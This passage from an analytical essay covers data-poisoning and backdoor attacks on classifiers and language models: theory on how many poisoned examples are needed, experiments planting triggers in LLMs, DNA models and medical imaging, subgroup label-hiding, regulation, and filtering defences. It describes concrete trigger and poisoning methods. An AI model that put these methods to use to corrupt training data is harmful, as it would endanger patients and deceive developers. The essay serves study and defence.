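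Suppose a certain device code appears in one clean patient record in a million, and an attacker adds records with that code, all labelled "no disease", until they make up 0.1% of the training data. Among training records with the code, poisoned records then outnumber clean ones by about 1,000 to 1. If a patient with a 90% chance of disease has the code in their record, their chance of disease according to the poisoned data is only 0.09%. The clean risk changes by at most one in a million. With a thousandth as much poison, the apparent chance would be 45%, which is still low enough to produce a wrong answer. If the code never appears in clean records, any amount of poison with the code is enough.

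*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) gives finite-sample bounds that follow the same pattern. Moving the triggered examples farther from the clean data reduces the harm to clean performance. For a move of a given size, the best direction is the one in which the clean density falls fastest.

Khan and Abusaqer tested backdoor attacks on logistic regression, linear SVMs and random forests, and found success rates between 96.7% and 100% at poison rates of 5% to 20%. On MNIST, accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. A random forest's resistance to random label flips therefore does not protect it against backdoors.

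### How strong the trigger has to be

The posterior formula describes a learner that can treat triggered inputs separately. A linear classifier has to handle clean and triggered inputs with the same weights, so the share of poison matters more. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives an exact solution for a case with two normally distributed classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction of one class and relabels those examples as the other class, and the learner minimises squared loss.

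A linear classifier is affected only by the difference between the average poison example and the average clean one. The weight it gives to the trigger is proportional to εα, where ε is the amount of poison and α is the strength of the trigger. A triggered test input multiplies that weight by α, so the effect depends on εα². Seddik and Seddik then add a single squared feature in the direction of the trigger. Its weight is proportional to εα² and its value on a triggered input is about α², so the effect depends on εα⁴. With a hundredth as much poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong to have the same effect on the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong to have the same effect on the second model. In both models, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to ε².

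The researchers fixed the squared feature's direction in advance, which favours the attacker. When they trained the direction as well, its overlap with the trigger was still 60% to 95% of the maximum. Tests with data modelled on three image collections gave exponents close to the predicted ones.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses backdoors in a related model with squared loss. In that model, increasing the share of poisoned training data makes the classifier respond more to a weak trigger but can make it respond less to a strong one.

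### A single poison record

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that one example can be enough. In the simplest case, every clean record has the value zero in some field, and a linear SVM minimises

½‖w‖² + C·(sum of the hinge losses).

The clean records do not affect the field's weight a, however many there are. If one poison record has the value m in that field and zero elsewhere, a minimises ½a² + C·max(0, 1 − am). When m is at least 1/√C, the solution is a = 1/m, which classifies the poison record correctly with zero hinge loss. The other weights are the same as without poison, so every clean patient gets the same prediction.

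The number of training records, N, would matter if the program averaged the losses but kept the penalty on large weights fixed. The constant C would then shrink as 1/N, so one poison record would need a value proportional to √N. If that value were capped, the attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the data. A detail of the training program that few users would think about can therefore determine whether the share or the number of poison records matters.

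When the clean data vary in the poison's direction, the guarantee of Peinemann and colleagues requires a record whose length grows roughly in proportion to N, and the clean risk changes by an amount of order 1/N. A filter for extreme values could catch such a record. The researchers did not study detection, but much smaller values than the theory requires were enough in their experiments.

### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

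The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, so larger models had more clean text. To each training set they added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish.

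With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. With 100, none did so reliably. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a roughly 20-fold difference.

Model size and clean data grew together in this comparison, so a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples might have offset the dilution of the poison. Two other results make this less likely to be the whole explanation. The 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models behaved similarly when trained on half or twice the usual amount of clean text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the attack succeeded with a given number of poison examples.

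### Why the number can matter

The mixture formula describes a learner with unlimited data. If a fixed share of that data, however small, is poisoned, the learner also receives unlimited poisoned examples, so the formula cannot show how many of them it takes to learn a backdoor.

Let e be the classifier's error on the poisoned distribution, and let R_T be its error on poison examples, meaning the fraction that do not get the attacker's label. Since e is at least ε·R_T,

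R_T ≤ e/ε.

If some rule in the family classifies both the clean and the poison examples correctly, an error-minimising learner with N examples has an error e of order d/N, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. If k of the examples are poison, ε is k/N, so R_T is at most of order d/k, which does not depend on N. An earlier bound by Manoj and Blum, which Peinemann and colleagues review, has the same form. The argument fails when no rule fits all the examples, because e then stops shrinking as N grows.

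Training step by step can have the same effect. Suppose a logistic classifier predicts disease for a patient with a score of f = 3, and has an extra weight that responds only to the trigger. Clean examples lack the trigger, so they don't change that weight. Each poison example, labelled healthy, lowers it by the step size times the probability the model gives to disease. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring changes in the other weights, about 40 poison examples bring the patient's score to zero when the trigger is present. The number of clean examples between them doesn't affect this.

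Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. The trigger's weight then fades between poison examples, so the poisoned share of the data matters again. Real networks also use the same parameters for many purposes, so clean examples can weaken a backdoor indirectly. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly made one backdoor less successful, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data.

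They also found that packing more poison into each batch made each poisoned example less effective. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poison, and that denser batches provide fewer updates for the same number of poisoned examples.

### Later experiments on number and share

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with the numbers of poison and clean examples varied separately. No run with fewer than 750 poison examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when poison made up 49% of the data. Reliable backdoors became common from about 1,000 poison examples, and there was no steady trend when the runs were grouped by poison share. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181, so these runs are much weaker evidence about heavy dilution than the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Clean data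 were still needed to confine the bad behaviour to inputs with the trigger.

The number of poison examples needed differs greatly between tasks. For a classifier made by fine-tuning a small add-on to a language model, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports an attack success rate of about 50% with 19 poison examples and more than 90% with 23. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed essentially constant. The figure of about 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of writing the poison.

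Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) kept the number of poison examples at 500 and varied the amount of clean data. A larger data set means more training steps, and one pass over a large set gave similar results to ten passes over a small one when the number of steps was the same. The backdoor, which made the model answer in German, also depended on the kind of clean data, and it did not appear when general instructions replaced all the clean number sequences.

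Behaviours that are harder to implant may need much more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a backdoor that had to survive several later stages of clean training. It succeeded 1.4% of the time with 2,500 poisoned documents and 20% of the time when poison made up 0.1% of the text. Because the total amount of text was fixed, we can't tell whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text made the difference. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the 250-document experiments, also cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

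Seddik and Seddik's theory, which they offer as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned examples, explains it only in part. In their model, a smaller share of poisoned examples always requires a stronger trigger, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger phrase throughout.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

How much poison could the best possible learner withstand? Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed an answer for each test case separately. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples with which some learner predicts the most likely label for that case with a certain probability. The conjecture is that, by inserting and removing about N/n examples in a training set of N, an attacker can make any learner do no better on that case than guessing at random. (The conjecture excludes learners that ignore the data and always give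 the same answer.)

The main argument compares two possible truths with different correct answers. Let δ be the total variation distance between their distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

1. One clean example differs between the two truths with probability δ, if we match the two distributions as closely as possible.
2. With n examples, the chance of any difference is at most nδ. A learner therefore needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the truths apart.
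3. An attacker can turn a sample of N examples from one truth into a sample from the other by changing δN of them on average.

Rare conditions take more data to learn and can be poisoned by corrupting a smaller share of it. If a fraction δ of records bears on a condition, a learner needs about n = 1/δ records to learn about it, and an attacker needs to change about N/n of the N training records. For instance, if only one record in 1,000 bears on the condition, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 records, and the attacker needs to corrupt about one record in 1,000.

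Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simplified problems, but it remains unproven in general. In one problem, the learner must match k groups of inputs to k labels. In another, it must memorise unrelated answers, and in a third, each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction.

The limit N/n, a fixed share of the data, applies to the best possible defence. Ordinary training can fail with far less poison, so the limit is consistent with the near-constant number of documents. A bigger training set would let an ideal learner tolerate more poison but might not help a standard one at all.

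### Counting the flips for one test case

For linear classifiers, researchers can directly estimate how many training labels an attacker must flip. Gupta and colleagues define a data set's robustness for a test case as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test case the attacker's label. This equals the fewest training errors, counted with the original labels, that a linear classifier can make while giving the test case the attacker's label.

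The lower bound comes from splitting the data into small parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. Any classifier makes at least the minimum number of errors on each part, so the sum cannot exceed the true minimum. The upper bound comes from finding a classifier that gives the wanted answer. With thousands of handwritten digits as training examples, two label flips were enough to make a linear classifier label a particular "0" as a "4". Across 15 public data sets, average robustness was as low as 3%.

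A low robustness means that a suitable classifier exists, but the victim's training program might choose another that fits the same labels. A high robustness can understate the risk. In the screening programme, no cut-off fits even the clean labels perfectly. Among 10,000 records, the best cut-off that classifies a patient with a score just under 3 as healthy makes about 850 errors, so the robustness for that patient is about 850. But the Bayes cut-off already makes about 700 errors, and each well-chosen flip narrows this gap of about 150 by two, so an error-minimising learner would change its answer after only about 76 flips.

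## What poisoning does to medical classifiers

Counting label flips or errors treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, and few clinics would agree. If a missed case costs c times as much as a false alarm, the answer "no disease" has an expected cost of cη(x), and the answer "disease" has an expected cost of 1 − η(x). The best cut-off on the posterior is where the two costs are equal, at

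1/(1 + c).

### Poisoning a cost-weighted cut-off

With c = 9, the best cut-off on the posterior is 10%, so the screening programme classifies people as positive at scores above 1, as before, with sensitivity and specificity both about 84%. Suppose an attacker relabels 30% of the sick as healthy, which changes 3% of all labels. The poisoned posterior is 0.7η(x), so the classifier predicts disease only when a person's true posterior exceeds 0.1/0.7, or 14.3%. This raises the score cut-off from 1 to 1.20.

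The table compares this attack with two other ways of mislabelling 3% of the examples. The figures are for a learner that recovers the poisoned posterior exactly. In the last column, each missed case counts as nine errors.

| Wrong labels in training | Score cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 286 |
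| 30% of the sick labelled healthy | 1.20 | 78.7% | 88.5% | 87.6% | 294 |
| 3.3% of the healthy labelled sick | 0.80 | 88.5% | 78.7% | 79.7% | 294 |
| 3% of all labels, at random | 0.84 | 87.7% | 79.9% | 80.7% | 291 |

Hiding cases makes this classifier more accurate. Out of 1,000 people, it misses about 5 more of the sick but flags 40 fewer of the healthy, so accuracy rises by 3.5 percentage points. Anyone who monitored only accuracy would think the programme had improved. The total loss rises by just 3%, because the clean cut-off minimised it and small moves away from a minimum change it little. That 3% is a net figure, which combines greater harm to the sick with a benefit to the healthy.

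A cut-off of 10% makes the classifier harder to defeat by relabelling sick patients as healthy. The attacker must relabel 90% of the sick before the classifier stops predicting disease, compared with half at the Bayes cut-off of 50%. But the lower cut-off also makes the classifier easier to defeat by relabelling healthy patients as sick. Relabelling a tenth of them brings every poisoned posterior above 10%, so the classifier flags everybody.

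Some programs apply the costs during training instead, by counting each positive record nine times. An error on a single record can then cost up to 9, so the comparison bound allows an excess cost of up to nine times the relative budget. Only poison with the label "disease" carries the extra weight. Take 9,700 clean records and a learner that picks the cheapest cut-off:

- 300 poison records with a score of −0.25 and the label "disease" lower the cut-off from 1 to −0.25, where the classifier flags 60% of healthy people.
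- 300 poison records with a score of 1.35 and the label "no disease" raise the cut-off to 1.35, where sensitivity is 74%.

In the programme that weighted all errors equally, 300 poisoned records were enough to stop the classifier detecting any cases. Weighting missed cases heavily therefore gives some protection against an attacker who wants to hide disease, but makes it easier for an attacker to overwhelm the clinic with false alarms.

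Much of the medical literature doesn't separate the two kinds of error. In 2015, Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, tested attacks on six learning algorithms and five healthcare datasets. The attacks worked even when the attacker knew only summary statistics of the training data. They also worked, though less well, when the attacker had no access to the data. Their countermeasure was to watch for changes in several accuracy measures. In the screening example, overall accuracy would rise, and only the fall in sensitivity would reveal the attack.

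*Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (2020) describes an experiment in which an attacker altered the recorded status of up to 30% of the training patients. At 30%, a random forest lost 2.15% of its accuracy and a regression model lost 28.21%. Khan and Abusaqer found the same pattern on pictures of digits and clothing. Accuracy alone does not show whether the extra errors were missed emergencies or false alarms.

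### Hiding disease in one group of patients

An attacker can relabel positive cases in one group as negative and leave the other labels alone. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested this on 26,684 chest X-rays with labels for signs of pneumonia. In each experiment they picked one group by age, sex or both, relabelled between 5% and 100% of its positive images as "no finding", and trained a DenseNet121 neural network on the altered data. They then measured the false negative rate, the share of pneumonia patients the network misses, on images with unaltered labels.

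Hiding 75% of the cases among women, or among patients under 20, significantly raised the targeted group's false negative rate but did not significantly change the AUROC within that group.

The posterior formula predicts this combination. A network can often infer a patient's age and sex from the X-ray, so it can learn a separate posterior for the group. Hiding some of the group's cases lowers that posterior without changing how patients rank within the group. The group's AUROC therefore stays the same, but fewer of its patients score above the cut-off used for all patients.

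Suppose a small group in the screening programme has the same distribution of scores as everyone else, and an attacker hides 75% of its cases. Its members now need a true posterior of 40% to reach the 10% cut-off. Sensitivity in the group falls from 84% to 54%, while its AUROC stays at 0.92. If the attacker hides all the cases, the training data has nothing from which to learn a ranking for the group. The experiment is also consistent with this, since the AUROC for under-20s fell below that of the whole test set only somewhere between 75% and 100% of cases hidden.

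Kulkarni and colleagues set the cut-off with Youden's J, which picks the point where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. In the screening example this is also a score of 1, where the posterior equals the prevalence. This method protects a clinic if an attacker hides 30% of cases in every group, because the apparent prevalence also falls by 30% and the cut-off on the score stays the same. The protection fails when the hidden cases all belong to one group, because the same cut-off applies to everyone.

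The researchers call these attacks "undetectable" because the network's overall performance did not change significantly. That is plausible for a small group such as under-20s. They were 6% of the training images, so hiding all of their cases changes less than 6% of the labels, and their share of patients limits their effect on the overall figures. The claim is less convincing for women, who were 41% of the test images, because a large rise in their false negative rate must raise the overall rate unless the rate among men falls. With five training runs per setting, a moderate change could also easily have missed statistical significance.

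I'd also be cautious about the study's vulnerability score, which measures how quickly a group's results become worse than the overall results as the attacker hides more cases. When the attack targeted women, the score was 3.91 for women and −3.91 for men, and the researchers took the negative value as a sign that the attack was selective. But the overall rate is an average of the two groups' rates, so if women do worse than average, men must do better than average, even if the attack harmed them too.

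The score also gives unstable rankings. Women were more vulnerable than men with DenseNet121 but less vulnerable with two other networks, although under-20s were the most vulnerable age group with all three. Smaller groups strongly tended to be more vulnerable under two alternative scores, but the researchers' preferred score showed no clear relation to group size. Patients over 80 had too few images (50 in the test set) for any conclusion, which is a problem because such an attack is hardest to notice in the smallest groups.

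The networks trained on altered labels also did worse on the targeted sex in two collections from other hospitals, which together held more than 420,000 X-rays. An external test set can reveal such an attack if evaluators break the results down by group. Comparing the groups with each other may not be enough. If the network initially did better than average on a group, an attacker could lower its performance on that group to the average, and the gap between groups would shrink.

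*Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) reports a similar experiment on lung CT scans. The researchers flipped up to 100% of one sex's cancer labels and measured the gap between the sexes' error rates on a scale where 0 means no gap. The gap came close to 1 with ordinary features from the scans, but never exceeded 0.046 with features processed to remove information about sex.

The processing stops the classifier from treating the sexes differently. The wrong labels then no longer harm one sex in particular, but they affect predictions for both. If half the patients are men and all the men's labels are wrong, a classifier that can't tell men from women learns a posterior of ½η(x) + ½(1 − η(x)), which is 50% for every patient. This classifier would have no gap between the sexes, but it would be useless. A small gap is therefore evidence that a classifier treats the sexes equally, but not that it diagnoses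 them accurately.

### Labels for one part of a gene

Some variants of the gene BRCA1 stop it working and greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, while others are harmless. A wrong classification can lead to unnecessary surgery or a missed chance to prevent cancer. Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, trained a logistic regression to tell the two kinds apart. Its inputs came from Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA sequences, and its labels from a laboratory experiment that measured each variant's effect.

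The data contained 3,644 variants, of which 823 stopped the gene working. The researchers flipped labels in both directions, but only among the 1,736 variants in the BRCT domain, a part of the gene. They averaged the results over ten random choices of which labels to flip. The table gives the AUROC for BRCT variants that the classifier had not trained on, measured against their true labels.

| BRCT labels flipped | Number of labels | Share of all labels | AUROC for BRCT variants |
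|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.849 |
| 10% | 174 | 4.8% | 0.826 |
| 20% | 347 | 9.5% | 0.817 |
| 40% | 694 | 19.1% | 0.793 |
| 60% | 1,042 | 28.6% | 0.732 |
| 80% | 1,389 | 38.1% | 0.576 |
| 100% | 1,736 | 47.6% | 0.415 |

Koilakos and colleagues highlight the fall from 0.849 to 0.415 in their introduction. That fall required wrong labels for every BRCT variant, nearly half of the data set, and few attackers could change that many labels without somebody noticing. The first rows are more relevant to a realistic attack, and there the classifier's score fell fairly little.

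In theory, a classifier with plenty of data that treated BRCT variants separately would produce a different curve. Random flips preserve rankings at rates below ½, so the AUROC would stay at 0.849 until half the labels were wrong, then fall to 0.151 as the ranking reversed. The actual classifier had limited data, which would explain the early losses. It also used a single set of weights for the whole gene, so correct labels elsewhere in the gene still improved its ranking of BRCT variants. This would explain why that ranking was slightly better than chance even with 80% of BRCT labels wrong.

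Because the domains share weights, flipping labels in one also worsens predictions in the other. Flipping all BRCT labels lowered the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.791 for the RING domain, another part of the gene where harmful variants matter clinically, even though the RING labels were untouched. Across the whole gene, the same attack lowered the AUROC from 0.886 to 0.661. Flipping all 795 RING labels instead lowered the AUROC to 0.649 for RING variants and to 0.789 for BRCT variants.

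In Koilakos and colleagues' results, the poisoned classifier seems to have mostly lost the ability to tell harmful BRCT variants from harmless ones. Its AUROC of 0.415 is much closer to guessing (0.5) than to a full reversal (0.151), and it gave most BRCT variants a probability of about 30% to 40% of being harmful. This is a milder failure than the researchers describe. They conclude that the classifier learned the reverse of the truth and would give doctors "confidently wrong guidance". The milder failure is still dangerous because truly harmful variants no longer stood out for follow-up.

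### Backdoors in health records

Intensive-care records have many gaps because staff can't take every measurement every hour. Many programs fill the gaps with earlier or typical values and give the classifier a record of which entries were missing, because that record improves its predictions. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used a particular pattern of gaps as a trigger.

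The researchers trained four kinds of model, including a linear model and two recurrent neural networks, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The data were public records of 17 clinical variables over each patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. In the attack, they replaced up to 5% of the training records with records that carried the trigger and the opposite label. To make the trigger less conspicuous, they used a neural network to generate patterns of missing values that resembled real ones.

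They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes. Random guessing scored about 0.115, the share of test patients who died. When 2% of the training data was poisoned, scores on records with the trigger fell by as much as 0.45, and every model did worse than guessing on those records. Scores on ordinary records fell by 0.01 on average. Poisoning 0.4% of the training data made the attack on the linear model succeed 98% of the time, compared with 3% for the group's earlier method, which added noise to the measurements.

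The attacker could aim to cause false alarms or missed deaths, and the second attack was harder to hide. To make the models miss deaths, the attacker had to alter the records of patients who died, which made up only 13.5% of the training data. Poisoning 5% of the training data therefore meant altering 37% of all recorded deaths, and the models also became worse at recognising deaths among ordinary patients. Poisoning 2% meant altering about 15% of the deaths, and the effect on ordinary patients was small.

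Joe and colleagues also aimed the backdoor at patients who weighed more than 80 kg. At first the trigger changed predictions for lighter patients too. Adding records of lighter patients with the trigger and their correct labels confined the damage more closely to the heavier group. But for missed deaths, two of the four models still did better than guessing on the heavier patients. Confining the backdoor to one group required extra poisoned records and worked less reliably than the basic attack.

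The attack works best on classifiers whose input includes information about missing values, and developers may leave that information out. The attacker also needs access to the training data and later to the patient's record, where somebody has to reproduce the pattern of missing values.

### Backdoors in scans and skin images

MRI scans of the brain have a uniform black background, so even a tiny change to it is consistent from one image to the next. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, raised the background of some tumour-free training images by one brightness step, which nobody would see, and labelled them as tumours. With a poison share of 10%, three neural networks each labelled all 150 tumour-free test images with the brighter background as tumours. The networks' best accuracy on the validation images was 98% to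 99%.

The researchers did not rescale each image's brightness before training, as many programs do. Rescaling can erase this trigger, so leaving it out favoured the attacker. The attack produced false alarms rather than missed tumours. An attack designed to cause missed tumours would probably work about as well, but it would have to make the networks ignore a visible tumour, which this experiment did not test.

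*Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks* also discusses triggers that nobody planned. Photographs of skin lesions often include rulers, stickers or pen marks that doctors have left on the skin. Nikulins and colleagues found 335 images with pen marks in the skin collection they used, of which 294 showed benign lesions and 41 malignant ones. For their attack they labelled all 335 as malignant, in a training set with 3,350 images of each class.

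The original labels could have done harm too. In a balanced set of that size, pen marks would appear on about 9% of benign images and 1% of malignant ones. A network could then learn that a pen mark means a lesion is benign, so marks made in ordinary clinical work would act as a trigger without any attacker. The network might miss a melanoma that a worried doctor had circled.

Backdoor research in this field has expanded from single networks to large pre-trained ones and from radiology to pathology. *BAPLe++* (2026) describes tests on three chest X-ray datasets and three tissue-image datasets, each 5% poisoned. The researchers average their results over every class an attacker might choose as the target. This average is a fair measure of the method, but it combines attacks that make a classifier label a tumour as healthy tissue with attacks that do the reverse, and a clinic would want separate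 figures for the two.

Two recent works disagree about how well researchers have covered medical poisoning. Asgar (2025) reviewed the literature in *Detecting Data Poisoning Attacks in Medical Imaging* and found a significant gap, while *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes backdoors in medical imaging as an established research area. Both seem right to me, because researchers have done a fair amount of work on triggers in images and much less on wrong labels that hide disease in a particular group, even though label attacks are simpler to carry out.

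### Backdoors in models of DNA

Koilakos and colleagues also planted backdoors in models that generate DNA sequences. Like language models, these are classifiers in the sense that they repeatedly predict the next piece of a sequence. The trigger was a short DNA sequence, and the attacker wanted the model to follow it with a meaningless repeated sequence.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on 50,000 stretches of DNA around variants from ClinVar, a public database that clinics consult when interpreting genetic tests. The model produced the attacker's sequence after the trigger 11.8% of the time with 860 poisoned stretches (1.7%), and 76% of the time with 1,720 (3.4%). It never produced that sequence on test sequences that contained neither the trigger nor anything resembling it.

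They also trained two smaller models from scratch. In five of six combinations of model and trigger, the backdoor worked almost every time once poison made up about 1% of the training data. This figure is probably low, because the researchers concentrated the poison towards the end of training, when little clean data remained to weaken the backdoor.

The sixth combination failed, and the posterior formula explains why. This model processes DNA in blocks of six letters, and the last block of the failed trigger was one of the most common in the training data, with about 31 million occurrences. The poison supplied only about 27,000 examples of the trigger. If the model's prediction depends only on the last block, the probability of the attacker's continuation should rise by about 0.0009 (27,000 divided by 31 million), from a natural value of 0.0016 to 0.0025. The median in the poisoned model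 was 0.0021.

The rarity of the last block can't be the whole explanation. For the two triggers that worked in this model, clean occurrences of the last block outnumbered poisoned ones by more than 200 to 1, yet the model gave the attacker's continuation a probability above 99%. The model must have used the earlier blocks of those triggers to tell them apart from clean data, and tests that replaced one block at a time support this.

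Koilakos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alber and colleagues of language models that answer medical questions. Replacing 0.001% of the training text made the models repeat clinical errors more often, but their scores on standard medical tests did not reveal the change. The study concerns false statements in generated text, so the 0.001% figure does not apply to a classifier that reads X-rays.

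### How many samples an attack needs

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) conclude from 41 earlier studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI whatever the size of the data set, usually with a success rate of at least 60%.

Abtahi and colleagues ran no attacks themselves and did not measure hospital systems. Most of the evidence they summarise comes from general benchmarks. Their entry for medical imaging lists standard photograph collections and "some medical imaging datasets", and its main reference is BadNets, which tested handwritten digits and traffic signs. The evidence for language models comes from ordinary text tasks, and the evidence for shared training and scheduling systems comes from simulations.

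The range is also specific to backdoors and doesn't predict the effect of other attacks. In the BRCA1 experiment, 174 and 347 wrong labels both fell within the range, but they lowered the AUROC by only 0.023 and 0.032. When an attacker hides cases without using a trigger, the effect depends on the fraction of cases hidden, so a fixed number of wrong labels has less effect in a larger data set. Even for backdoors, the number of poisoned examples needed in the language model experiments varied from about 20 to more than 1,000.

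I still think the range of 100 to 500 poison examples is useful as a warning. Medical image collections often hold 10,000 to 50,000 images, and several backdoor experiments have succeeded with a few hundred poison examples in sets of that size or larger, so a hospital would be unwise to rely on the size of its data set for protection. But it shouldn't treat the range as an estimate of how many poison examples an attack on its own classifier would need.

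Abtahi and colleagues consider 50 hospitals that each contribute 20,000 images, with 250 poisoned images coming from one hospital. The poisoned images make up 0.025% of the combined data, a share the researchers describe as invisible to statistical checks. They make up about 1.2% of that hospital's images, so checking each hospital separately would have a better chance of finding them.

Their estimate that detection would usually take 6 to 12 months is less well supported. It comes from expert judgement about eight invented scenarios, and they present it as a projection for planning. They rate their confidence in three of the scenarios as low, including one in which people are hired to visit clinics and give false medical histories.

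### Who could change medical data

An attacker can change labels without breaking into the training program. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, record-keeping staff, data analysts and research coordinators as people who can add or edit training data in their normal work. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that an attack on labels requires no access to the images, which may be stored in a separate and better protected system.

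Data from outside the hospital are another way in:

- Public genetic databases accept submissions from many laboratories, and Koilakos and colleagues note that their procedures favour volume and broad participation over resistance to attack.
- Anyone who distributes a public data set could alter it before others download it, which is the scenario that Joe and colleagues assume.
- A company that sells a pre-trained model could pass a backdoor on to every hospital that adapts it, whether or not the company knows about it.
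- In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. As *Federated Learning for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Neural Networks* explains, a dishonest participant can corrupt either its own data or the updates it sends.

Building a classifier in-house removes some of these routes, but poisoning could still come from the hospital's own staff or any pre-trained components. Privacy rules can also slow an investigation. Abtahi and colleagues argue that US and European law both allow hospitals to analyse records for security, but that many hospitals avoid large searches of identifiable patients' records because they fear breaking the rules. This is their interpretation of the law, not legal advice.

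None of these studies documents a confirmed case of poisoning in a medical classifier in clinical use, and Abtahi and colleagues say that their scenarios are not documented incidents. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because poisoning that affected only a small group of patients would look much like an ordinary flaw in the classifier. Without known cases, nobody can sensibly estimate how often such attacks happen.

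### Accidental errors compared with poisoning

Wrong labels are common in medicine even without an attacker. Doctors disagree about the same image, and Abtahi and colleagues put the disagreement among expert radiologists at 3% to 5% of cases. The labels in large X-ray collections are usually extracted from written reports by a program, which sometimes gets them wrong. According to the review *AI-based radiodiagnosis using chest X-rays*, Jang and colleagues added label errors to three such collections and found that neural networks were sensitive to the errors. *Defending the Defender* summarises work by Shanthini and colleagues, who found on three medical datasets that wrong labels did more harm than wrong measurements.

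Accidental labelling errors can affect different patients from those affected by an attack of the same size. In the screening table, mislabelling 3% of people at random lowers the cut-off and causes more false alarms, because most people are healthy and so most of the errors label healthy people as cases. An attacker who mislabels the same 3%, but only by marking cases as healthy, raises the cut-off.

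Accidental label errors are not always random, though, and the same errors affect the classifier in the same way whether they are accidental or deliberate. If the program that reads the reports overlooks 30% of positive findings, the posterior is 0.7η(x), exactly as if an attacker had hidden those cases. If doctors have historically missed a disease more often in one group of patients, the labels already contain the kind of error that Kulkarni and colleagues introduced in their attack.

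An attacker, however, can choose where the errors fall. The 30 well-placed flips had the same effect as 300 random ones, and an attacker can also use a trigger that is absent from clean data. Accidental errors rarely fall in the worst possible place, although pen marks on skin images come close. A hospital therefore has reason to check each group for hidden cases even if it considers a deliberate attack very unlikely.

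### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body. Article 10 requires the training data for such a system to be as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires protection against attempts to exploit the system's weaknesses, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Although the Act addresses poisoning explicitly, it does not set a particular test or a share of poisoned data that a classifier must withstand. Abtahi and colleagues fairly criticise it for lacking specific requirements for adversarial testing.

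The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices. According to Abtahi and colleagues, its guidance as of late 2025 covers a product's whole life, with plans agreed in advance for changes to a model and continuous monitoring of its performance. They found that the guidance focuses more on gradual drift than on deliberate manipulation. Separately, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for handling security weaknesses and a list of software components.

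A list of software components would help trace a compromised library, but it would not show that somebody had relabelled 300 patients. Performance monitoring could reveal the effect of those labels if the manufacturer tracked sensitivity in each patient group. If it tracked only accuracy, it might even see an improvement, as the screening example suggests.

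## Training methods and checks that limit the damage

Training on poisoned data minimises (1 − ε)L_P(f) + εL_Q(f), and most defences are meant to shrink the second term. Filters restrict which examples Q can contain. Capped and trimmed losses limit how much one example can add to the total, and robust averages limit how much the poison can change the gradient. Voting schemes train many models on separate parts of the data, so that a poison example can affect only one or a few of them.

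### Filtering out unusual examples

A filter scores how unusual each example looks, discards those above a threshold and trains on the rest. If F is the set of examples that would pass, the learner minimises the average loss over the training examples in F, and the attacker can use only admissible examples that also lie in F. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such scores:

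- the distance from the average of the example's class
- the same distance, measured only along the line that joins the two class averages
- the loss under a model trained on all the data
- the distance from the few directions in which the data vary most
- the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

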